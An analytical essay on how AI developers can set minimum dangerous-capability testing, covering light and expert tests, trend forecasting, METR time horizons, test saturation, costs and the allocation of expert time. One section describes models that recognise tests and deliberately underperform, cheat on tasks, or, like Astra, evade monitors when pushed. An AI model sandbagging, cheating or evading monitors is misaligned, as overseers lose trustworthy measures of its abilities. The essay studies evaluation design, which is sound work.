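General knowledge is nearly useless for predicting hacking ability among these seven models. The model with the lowest MMLU-Pro score had the second-highest score on Cybench. Programming predicts hacking almost as well as a second hacking test does. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, however, and the true correlation for programming could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to above 0.9. All seven also do well on MMLU-Pro, so their scores vary too little to predict much. General knowledge would probably predict hacking better across a wider range, from very weak models to the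 best, which supports its use by developers well behind the frontier.

Programming ability may not predict persuasiveness at all. OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with deep research, a research tool it had also tested by February 2025. Deep research scored 30 points higher at programming but won only 24% of its games in MakeMeSay, a persuasion test, while GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games. A developer that used programming scores to decide which model needed a persuasion test would have picked the wrong one, at least according to the MakeMeSay results.

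Training data can also make a model's ability in one domain differ from its ability in others. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had strong general scores but was weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about attacking computers, so those answers would have contained little about hacking.

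*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its next model before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. No one could have predicted that drop from general scores alone, so a developer that relies on them also needs to check what went into the training data.

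Yet the drop in hacking ability was fairly small, perhaps because much of that ability comes from being good at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises "major advances in coding". Removing data is therefore no reason to skip the test afterwards.

The previous Kimi model had scored 33% on the same hacking test. A developer that took this score as proof that hacking was far from its danger threshold, and skipped the test for the next release, would have missed a 48-point rise in a model that anyone can download. A rise in programming scores might have warned the developer, but a light hacking test would have measured the change directly while there was still time to keep the weights private.

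## What repeated light tests show about trends, and how they mislead

The earlier Kimi model's 33% score showed roughly how good it was at hacking, but not how fast its successors would improve. To estimate that, a developer needs scores from several models on comparable tests.

Suppose a developer gives its latest model the same light test every quarter and gets scores of 20, 26, 33, 41 and 50, and the danger threshold is 80. The average gain is 7.5 points a quarter, so a straight line reaches 80 a year after the last test. But the gains have been growing, from 6 points to 7, 8 and 9. If they keep growing by a point each time, the next scores will be 60, 71 and 83, and scores will pass 80 about eight months after the last test. A developer with only the first and last scores would draw the same straight line and couldn't see that the gains were growing.

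A less alarming explanation for the growing gains is that the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grew steadily. Odds that start at 1 to 4 and grow about 41% a quarter produce these five scores, reaching even odds at the last test. If that growth continues, the score will reach 80 after another year, with gains shrinking as it nears the maximum of 100.

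| Quarters after the last test | Straight line | Growing gains | Steady growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 60 | 59 |
| 2 | 65 | 71 | 67 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 83 | 74 |
| 4 | 80 | 96 | 80 |

The three forecasts hardly differ at the next test, so the developer would need at least two more to tell them apart. Until then, planning for the earliest date would be prudent. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability, because none has a scale on which each point always represents the same improvement. A curve may therefore bend because of the test rather than the models.

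The apparent acceleration could also easily be due to chance. If each test had 400 fresh questions, the average gain of 7.5 points would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, while the acceleration of one point a quarter would have a margin of 2.4 points. Five light tests can therefore show that scores are rising, but not whether the rise is speeding up. Using the same questions every time narrows both margins, because an unusually easy selection then raises every score alike.

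### Forecasts the EU code requires

Measure 1.1 of the EU code requires developers to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers. Samwald and colleagues allow the forecast to be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the developer has to justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The developer must also use its best efforts to gather relevant information after release.

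A developer with only one score could use a rate of progress estimated from other sources, since the code allows forecasts that draw on surveys or on estimates made with other developers. That might be good enough for a company whose models resemble everyone else's, but it would work badly for one like Moonshot, which removed cyberattack material from its training data.

The code's lighter tests could supply the missing series, because a developer may choose calendar dates as its trigger points. OpenAI says instead that it may run such tests "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. This could produce many scores after an alarm and few from before it, when a developer would want to establish the normal rate of progress.

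OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of the document the company must give the AI Office, contains no forecast dates, though the full document may. The duty to forecast applies only to risks for which the developer has defined tiers, so OpenAI has nothing to forecast for manipulation because it lacks usable tiers for that risk.

For one of Anthropic's thresholds, only a series of test results across models can show that it has been reached. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

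METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it investigated the question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026, cited above as thezvi) reports the main result, that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the previous nineteen months, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already, while the company says it "may imminently meet" it. The interval is wide enough for either to be right. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

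### METR's time horizons

METR also publishes the best-known series of scores. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve passes 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures would imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks.

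METR adds, in the title of its update, that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that the models have outgrown the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes how this affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. METR had few very long tasks, so a handful of successes or failures could change the estimate a lot. It had also guessed how long many of those tasks take people instead of measuring it.

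In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the Opus 4.6 result, she thought this was much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, which suggests that her first guess was reasonable, although the tasks had become harder in the meantime.

Adding longer tasks helps, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. The most important abilities may also be the hardest to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. A program can't reliably judge whether an evaluation is useful, so a light test can't measure this ability.

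Even a large error in the horizon may shift a forecast by only a few months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Suppose a developer set a threshold at 160 hours, about a month of work. From a horizon of 27 hours, the trend would reach it in roughly nine months. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so the error would move that date by a little over four months.

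The reanalysis could not check whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. If they did, those people would have finished sooner, making the tasks look shorter than they are, and recent models would be improving faster than the series shows.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different distortion in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would appear to improve sharply even if its improvement was ordinary.

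Whether the trend applies outside the test is more doubtful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work, at an 80% success rate. The benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived them from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than projections of METR's chart suggest. A developer that treats a benchmark trend as a trend in real ability could expect the danger far too early.

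### The UK's record across several domains

METR's chart covers mainly software, so it wouldn't show a change in how well models help with chemistry, for example. The AI Security Institute's record is broader. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023 and, before that report, had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies.

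The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas in which the institute looked for trends: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. This is close to having an outsider provide minimum coverage. The institute chooses what to test, so a developer can't create a gap in the record by deciding that a domain is far from a danger threshold. The institute can also compare models from different companies, which is hard to do with the companies' own scores because each company uses its own tests and tools.

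Starting tests early also makes it easier to detect a change in the trend. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress on four measures and found it on three. The fourth had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With so little earlier data, Epoch could have detected only a large change. A tester that waits until a domain looks dangerous may also have too little earlier data to detect smaller changes.

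But a public overview can't replace tests on each model. If a horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, and several new models may come out between one overview and the next. METR's chart also has gaps. On the page for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

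A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench shows that it could do everything on the test, but not how much more it could do. The next model can't score higher, so the trend in scores goes flat even if ability is still rising fast.

Saturation also undermines the mixed policy. Once every new model sets off the alarm, developers can no longer use the light test to decide which models need expert testing. In the earlier example of 400 checks, they would again need to run 400 expert tests.

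Tests saturate first in domains near a threshold, where developers are probably bringing in experts anyway. In a remote domain, scores are low, so a test can stay useful longer. Saturation is therefore a weaker objection to minimum coverage than it appears.

Domains far from a danger threshold have the opposite problem. If the test is too hard, every model scores close to zero and real progress doesn't show. GPT-4.5's score of 2% on professional-level hacking exercises would therefore have been a poor start to a series. A test meant to show a trend needs some tasks that today's models can already do and some that are far beyond them.

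### When the test changes along with the model

Better elicitation can be mistaken for a better model. Suppose the developer in the first example had given its fifth model improved software tools, and the model had scored 59 instead of 50. A straight line through the first and last scores would reach the threshold of 80 after about six months instead of a year.

To find out what had happened, the developer could test the fourth model again with the new tools. If its score rose from 41 to 50, the tools would account for 9 points and the models would be improving no faster than before. But 59 would still be the better estimate of what the fifth model can do, because its users may have good tools too. From 59, at the old rate of 7.5 points a quarter, the developer has a little over eight months.

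A developer therefore needs two versions of a light test. One keeps the questions, tools and number of attempts the same for every model, so that the scores are comparable. The other uses the best methods available, so that the latest score doesn't understate what the model can do. Whenever the developer changes the fixed version, it should run the old and new forms on at least one model to connect the two series of scores.

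The EU code requires the second kind in a full assessment, where elicitation must be at least state of the art. Because the state of the art changes, scores from successive assessments won't form a consistent series by themselves. Developers must still tell the AI Office how scores compare across model versions and test settings. Connecting the two series in this way would make that comparison much more useful.

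### Models that recognise tests

If a model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them, its scores might level off just as it becomes dangerous, and the developer could mistake this for a natural slowdown in progress.

OpenAI includes the ability to deliberately underperform on tests in its tiers for loss of control. At Tier 1, the lowest, a model can understand that it is being evaluated if someone prompts it, and may subtly underperform when told to. At Tier 2, it can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. A low score in another domain, such as biology or hacking, is therefore less reassuring if the model scores highly for loss of control, which is a good reason to include loss of control in any minimum set of tests.

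Testers have some ways to check whether a model is strategically underperforming. METR used an AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 during its tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this helped to establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can raise scores in a series of tests because a model that finds a way round a task may get credit for an ability it lacks. METR warned that the method would need considerable work as models became more capable. Astra has since evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to, so a similar check on Astra would be less convincing.

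The EU code requires developers to minimise the risk of such deception in full assessments but not in the lighter tests between them, which are the tests most likely to form a regular series.

### Why a low score is better evidence than a high one

Under OpenAI's asymmetry, a low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. This is because an attacker usually has to complete several steps to cause a disaster, and a light test covers one or two of them. If a model is no help with a step the attack requires, it probably can't make the attack possible. Even if it helps a great deal with that step, the attacker may still fail at the others.

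The light test used to illustrate the mixed view catches 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm on 20% of safe ones. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, a low score reduces that chance to 1.4%. A high score raises it only to 33%, so even after an alarm the model is probably safe.

The asymmetry depends on good elicitation. Elicitation keeps improving after a test, so a low score can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. Ruling out a dangerous capability therefore requires a margin for better elicitation and a date for the next test.

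The best evidence that a high score can prove little comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance.

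The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues cite evidence that leading models of the same generation were outperforming experts on written benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. OpenAI's older o1 had come fairly close to the expert average on BioLP-Bench. Before the trial, a group of specialists and expert forecasters expected such scores to mean practical help. They predicted that 27% of people with AI would finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it.

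The trial's records suggest why so few did. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Many of the skills also seem easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But the trial also found some signs that the models helped. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

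So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference in the main result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The models also date from the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

If developers had treated high scores on written biology tests as proof of danger, they would therefore have raised a false, or at least premature, alarm. The trial doesn't show that low scores give false reassurance, because it included no low-scoring models. Developers can also compare later light test results with the scores of the models in the trial. If a new model scores about the same, the trial's result probably still applies, but a far higher score is a reason to run another trial.

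### Which light tests to keep

A light test belongs in the minimum if a low score would be clear evidence that the danger is less likely, or if its scores are comparable enough to show a trend. Neither MakeMePay nor xAI's count of refused biology questions meets either condition.

| Light test | Use in a minimum | When to retire it |
|---|---|---|
| An easy version of a step that the harm requires | Ruling out a threshold | Nearly every new model sets off the alarm, or experts find a dangerous model that the test had cleared |
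| A fixed set of tasks, from easy to very hard | Showing a trend | The best models approach the maximum, or the answers have leaked into training data |
| A check for cheating and deliberate underperformance | Deciding how far to trust the other scores | It misses models that testers have told to underperform |

There may not yet be a light test for manipulation that is good enough to include. If there isn't one, the developer would do better to report the domain as unassessed and contribute to an occasional trial with people than to publish a score nobody can interpret.

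A developer should start building a replacement well before a test saturates. In the first example, a score of 50 that rises by 9 points a quarter would pass 90 in little more than a year. Starting early lets the developer give both tests to two or three models before dropping the old one. It may not have to drop the old test entirely, because a test that is too easy for its flagship can still be useful for a smaller, weaker model.

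## What a minimum costs and what it displaces

Under a testing minimum, somebody has to build each light test, run it on every model, interpret the scores and replace the test before it saturates. Running a test mostly uses computing power, which a large developer can add quickly. Building a test and interpreting its results use specialists' time, which is much harder to increase.

### Building a test and keeping it current

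Writing a good set of questions can cost as much as an experiment with people. METR (2026) reports that the biology trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million. It compares the trial with two sets of biology questions: the Virology Capabilities Test, which cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks and cost $2.9 million.

Tests that compare models with people are expensive because the people have to be paid. The Decoder reports that METR assumed $150 an hour for human experts when it compared their cost with that of AI on a programming project. At that rate, the 3,200 hours of timing in the earlier example of 50 long tasks would cost $480,000.

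A developer can reuse a question set on every new model, but only while it is still hard for models. If LAB-Bench stayed useful for 18 months, it would have cost about $1.9 million a year, the same as one biology trial. METR similarly notes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months.

Vanschoren suggests that regulators review safety benchmarks every six months, with standing groups of experts to develop and validate new ones. Some of this upkeep is cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI model to look for faults in benchmark tasks, at an average cost of about 60 cents a task. Checking a 500-task benchmark this way costs $200 to $400. But someone still has to write replacements for faulty tasks, and a specialist has to judge whether a virology question still concerns a real obstacle for an attacker.

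### Running a test once

Published costs vary widely, even for the same test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures for many automated tests, including these:

| Test | What the AI does | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
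| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Works on seven AI research problems | $140 to $840, computing only |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 AI research papers | About $9,500 |

Only the last three relate directly to a listed danger, the automation of AI research. But an automated hacking test also has the model take many steps with software tools, so its cost is probably in the same range.

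Much of the variation in cost comes from the model's price and the software around it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of a run on SWE-bench Verified at $163, but a single task cost from 8 cents to $32. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of a related test that includes images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models.

Spending more doesn't guarantee better elicitation, so a developer can't show that it tried hard just by reporting how much it spent. On a set of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42% right.

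Repeating a test multiplies the cost. Running nine benchmarks on nine models cost about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each model on each benchmark. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Testers of ordinary products repeat a test to see whether the model succeeds every time. In danger testing, one success in ten may matter, as under Meta's cyber rules, but the tester still pays for all ten attempts.

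These prices rarely rule out a light test. In the earlier example of what a test is worth, an automated test in a remote domain reduced expected losses by $50,000. One run of any test in the table costs far less than that. Eight runs would still be worth paying for with every test except PaperBench, which would cost about $76,000.

Developers can also use shorter versions of tests. For tests with fixed questions, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For tests in which the AI has to carry out long tasks, the saving is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. *PACE* (2026) instead predicts a model's scores on long tasks from its answers to selected cheaper questions. Its predictions were off by less than 4 points on average, at under 1% of the usual cost.

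This kind of prediction can save money when a model resembles earlier ones, but it is a poor way to look for surprises because it depends on how abilities were correlated in those earlier models.

### Paying people to read the results

An automated score can be wrong in ways that only become clear when somebody reads what the model did. On two of the nine benchmarks, faults in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs. In an early version of the airline test, an AI that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

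Suppose a light test has 100 tasks with ten attempts at each, and an engineer reads 5% of the attempts at ten minutes apiece. The reading takes a little over eight hours. Five domains take about a week of work per model, not counting follow-up on strange results. An automated minimum therefore uses some staff time, though an engineer can do much of the reading and call in a specialist when necessary.

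Expert tests take much longer. Samwald and colleagues set the EU code's guideline for most tests at 20 business days or more. That covers designing or adapting the test, fixing its faults, running it and analysing the results. The guideline is for calendar time, so the amount of work depends on the size of the team.

Expert red-teaming has no standard price. At $150 an hour, one specialist working full time for 20 days would cost $24,000, so a team of three would cost $72,000. The cost could be much higher for people with rare skills or security clearance.

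Uplift trials require the most resources. METR reports that a team of four spent more than a year setting up and running the biology trial. A trial without a laboratory is easier to organise. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had beginners work through ten biology tasks entirely on computers, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Such a trial can show whether AI helps people plan and solve problems, but not whether they can then carry out the laboratory work.

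### Why cheaper computing doesn't free up experts

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an advanced science exam for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for $0.0004 a question. The cost of a 200-question test would have dropped from about $60 to $0.08.

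Falling prices save a developer much less when it tests a new flagship, because it has to test that model rather than a cheaper one that matches last year's best. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that prices fall somewhat more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. Good elicitation also requires giving the model plenty of computing power.

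Even if the full 13-fold saving applied, it would reduce only the cost of computing. Suppose a test needs $10,000 of computing and ten days of a specialist's time, costing $12,000. A year later the computing costs about $770, and the total has fallen by 42%. In the following year the total falls by only another 6%, because nearly all of it now pays for the specialist, who still needs ten days.

Cheap tests can increase the demand for experts, who have to investigate the false alarms. If a light test gives a false alarm on 20% of safe models, a developer that tests ten safe versions in five domains gets about ten false alarms. If lower prices encourage it to test 50 versions, it gets about 50. The developer would do better to spend some of the savings on longer and more realistic automated tests that raise fewer false alarms.

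According to METR, the main barrier to more trials like the biology one is a shortage of skilled people, particularly good organisers. AI can already check records for obvious faults and may eventually do more of this work, but METR's attempt to have models design evaluations suggests that the harder parts still need people.

### Dividing 100 expert-days

The cost of a minimum that includes expert time is therefore best measured by what those experts would otherwise have done. Suppose a developer has 100 expert-days to divide among five domains before a release. A missed crossing would do equal harm in each. After *d* days of testing in a domain, the chance of missing a crossing there is e^(−*d*/20). That is 78% after five days, 37% after 20 and 5% after 60. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold in a domain, then

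expected missed crossings = the sum of *p* × e^(−*d*/20) over the five domains

All the figures are invented. The table compares spending all the testing days on the two domains nearest a danger threshold with reserving five days for each of the others.

| Domain | Estimated chance of a crossing | Days if concentrated | Days with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 61 | 53.5 |
| B | 10% | 39 | 31.5 |
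| C | 2% | 0 | 5 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 5 |
| E | 1% | 0 | 5 |
| **Expected missed crossings** | | **0.078** | **0.080** |

The minimum is slightly worse if the estimates are right. It takes 15 days from A and B, where expected misses rise from 0.028 to 0.041. Expected misses in the three remote domains fall from 0.050 to 0.039.

The difference is small because the first days in a domain are the most productive. The first day in C lowers expected misses by 0.00098, while the 61st day in A lowers them by 0.00073. Even if the estimates are right, complete concentration is not quite the best policy. The best split would give C and D about three and a half days each and E none, for a total of 0.077.

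Now suppose that the developer has badly misjudged the remote domains, and the true chance of a crossing is 10% in each. Expected misses are 0.328 with concentration and 0.275 with the minimum. The minimum now prevents about 0.053 missed crossings, compared with a cost of about 0.002 when the estimates are right. If *w* is the chance of being that wrong, the policies are equally good when

0.0019 × (1 − *w*) = 0.0534 × *w*

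which gives a *w* of about 3.4%. If the developer thinks it more likely than that that it has misjudged the domains this badly, it should reserve the days. For a smaller mistake, where the true chance is 5% in each remote domain, the break-even point is about 8.5%.

The developer must not count the same doubt twice. If it chose 2% for domain C because it was almost certain the danger was absent but allowed that it could be wrong, the 2% already includes the possibility of error, and adding another 3.4% would exaggerate the case for the minimum. The decision should rest on the average chance of a crossing after allowing for mistakes in both directions. The minimum is better when these chances for C, D and E add up to more than about 5.8%. The original estimates add up to 5%, slightly below that figure.

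Nobody can estimate such chances accurately enough to tell 5% from 5.8%. Under these assumptions, a small minimum is a reasonable precaution, but the calculation doesn't strongly favour either policy unless the developer has reason to distrust its estimates.

The developer could also allocate the 100 days as results come in, spending a little time in every domain and the rest wherever the first results look worrying. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tested a similar method for choosing software agents, starting with all the candidates and gradually concentrating on the promising ones. On one benchmark, the method met its target for picking a good agent at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. Safety testing is harder, though, because the tester needs to find every dangerous domain, while someone choosing an agent can usually accept the second-best. Dropping a domain too early could mean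 missing a threshold crossing.

### When five days reveal nothing

The example assumes that an expert starts learning something on the first day. That is plausible if a good test already exists and the expert only has to run it on a new model. If the expert must first work out how an attack would happen, build a realistic task and get the software running, five days may produce no evidence. The EU code's 20 business days suggest that such preparation is often needed.

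Suppose A and B have working tests, but each remote domain needs ten days of preparation before its test can detect anything. Reserving five days for each remote domain then raises expected misses from 0.078 to 0.091, or from 0.328 to 0.341 if the remote domains are more dangerous than the developer thought. The minimum takes time from A and B without letting the remote tests detect anything, so no amount of doubt about the estimates can justify it.

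A longer minimum would produce evidence about the remote domains but take far more time from A and B. If one specialist spent 20 days on each remote domain, only 40 days would remain for A and B. Even with no preparation needed, expected misses would be 0.146 if the estimates were right, nearly double the figure for concentration. If each remote domain's true chance were 10%, expected misses would be 0.238, lower than with concentration. The longer minimum would make sense only if the developer thought there was at least about a 43% chance that the estimates were that wrong.

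The case for a minimum depends on its size and on whether a usable test already exists. Requiring five expert-days of testing in every domain could make sense for cyberattack, where researchers have published many tests, but be pointless for manipulation, where testing is at an early stage. In a domain without a good test, those five days might do more good as part of a longer project to build one.

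### Taking turns among remote domains

The developer could spend all 15 days on one of the three remote domains at each release, rotating through them, instead of giving each domain five days every time. This gives the expert time to prepare and still do some testing. The table shows the averages over a full round of three releases.

| Use of 15 expert-days per release | Expected misses if the estimates are right | Expected misses if remote domains are really 10% each | Chance of being that wrong at which it beats concentration |
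|---|---|---|---|
| Five days each, no preparation needed | 0.080 | 0.275 | 3.4% |
| Five days each, at least five days' preparation needed | 0.091 | 0.341 | Never |
| One domain in turn, ten days' preparation | 0.088 | 0.319 | 50% |
| One domain in turn, five days' preparation | 0.085 | 0.302 | 19% |

Preparation might take ten days the first time a developer tests a domain, and updating the test for the domain's next turn might take only five. Taking turns is therefore hard to justify by the first round's results alone, but it becomes more worthwhile once the tests exist. If no preparation were needed, giving every domain five days would be better than taking turns, because the developer would get the most productive days of testing in all three domains.

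Testing domains in turn can delay detection. If a model crosses a domain's danger threshold just after that domain's turn, no expert will examine the domain again for another three releases. With a release every two and a half months, roughly the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that is seven or eight months. The earlier estimate from Mythos Preview suggested that a large jump could cut a domain's distance from the threshold from 24 months to 11, and a seven-month cycle would be just about short enough to catch that.

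Uplift trials are too slow for such a cycle. METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, with ordinary benchmarks for models released in between. If the trials rotated among three domains far from a danger threshold, each domain would get one every 18 months. That would be too late for the largest jump, so a domain should get the next trial if a light test raises an alarm.

METR adds that its proposal makes sense only if a developer can partly reverse a release, for example by tightening safeguards. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has a much stronger reason to bring in experts for every domain before release.

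### Sharing tests

Preparation is also the easiest part of the work to share. If five developers each spend ten expert-days preparing a test in each of three remote domains, they use 150 expert-days. If one group prepares the tests for everyone, it uses 30, which leaves 120 for other work.

Each developer could then spend all five of its days in a remote domain on testing, and the break-even chance would return to 3.4%. In practice, a developer would need some time to adapt the tests to its own model and software. If that took two of the five days, the break-even chance would be about 17%, slightly better than taking turns with five days' preparation. Sharing also lets experts look at every remote domain on every release, which avoids the delay.

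The EU code's recital on cooperation recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and small companies can ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. Vanschoren describes two shared tools that already exist. Inspect is a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that includes cyber tests. AI Luminate is a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, which keeps some of the questions private so that developers can't train their models to pass.

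Developers could also share the results of expensive runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that a company, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model. If the first published full records in a standard format, the others could spend their money on new questions. That works for a programming test, but the records of a biology test may contain the instructions that the test is meant to keep from attackers, so only a trusted institute could hold them.

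Sharing saves the most money on uplift trials because most of their costs are fixed. METR suggests that AI companies could pool the money, or that public safety institutes could run the trials. If five companies split the cost of two $1.9 million trials a year, each would pay $760,000 annually. METR also says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But if participants can choose freely among several companies' models, as they could in the biology trial, the result applies only to the models as a group. To find out which model caused an improvement, the organisers would need separate groups of participants, and therefore more people.

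A shared test also gives every developer the same blind spots. If five developers write their own chemistry tests, one may notice a danger that the others overlook, but if all five use the same test, five reassuring results may be little better evidence than one. A leak of the questions would also spoil the test for everyone. The developers could reduce both problems by sharing the basic test and having each company's experts spend part of their time on whatever it leaves out.

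Public institutes have a further advantage, because a developer can't make their tests easier when its model is about to fail. But institutes draw on the same small pool of experts as the companies, and they may not be able to test every model in time. AI companies launched four frontier models while the biology trial was running. An institute would need less of its experts' time if it prepared the tests, let developers run them, and checked only some of the results than if it tested every release itself.
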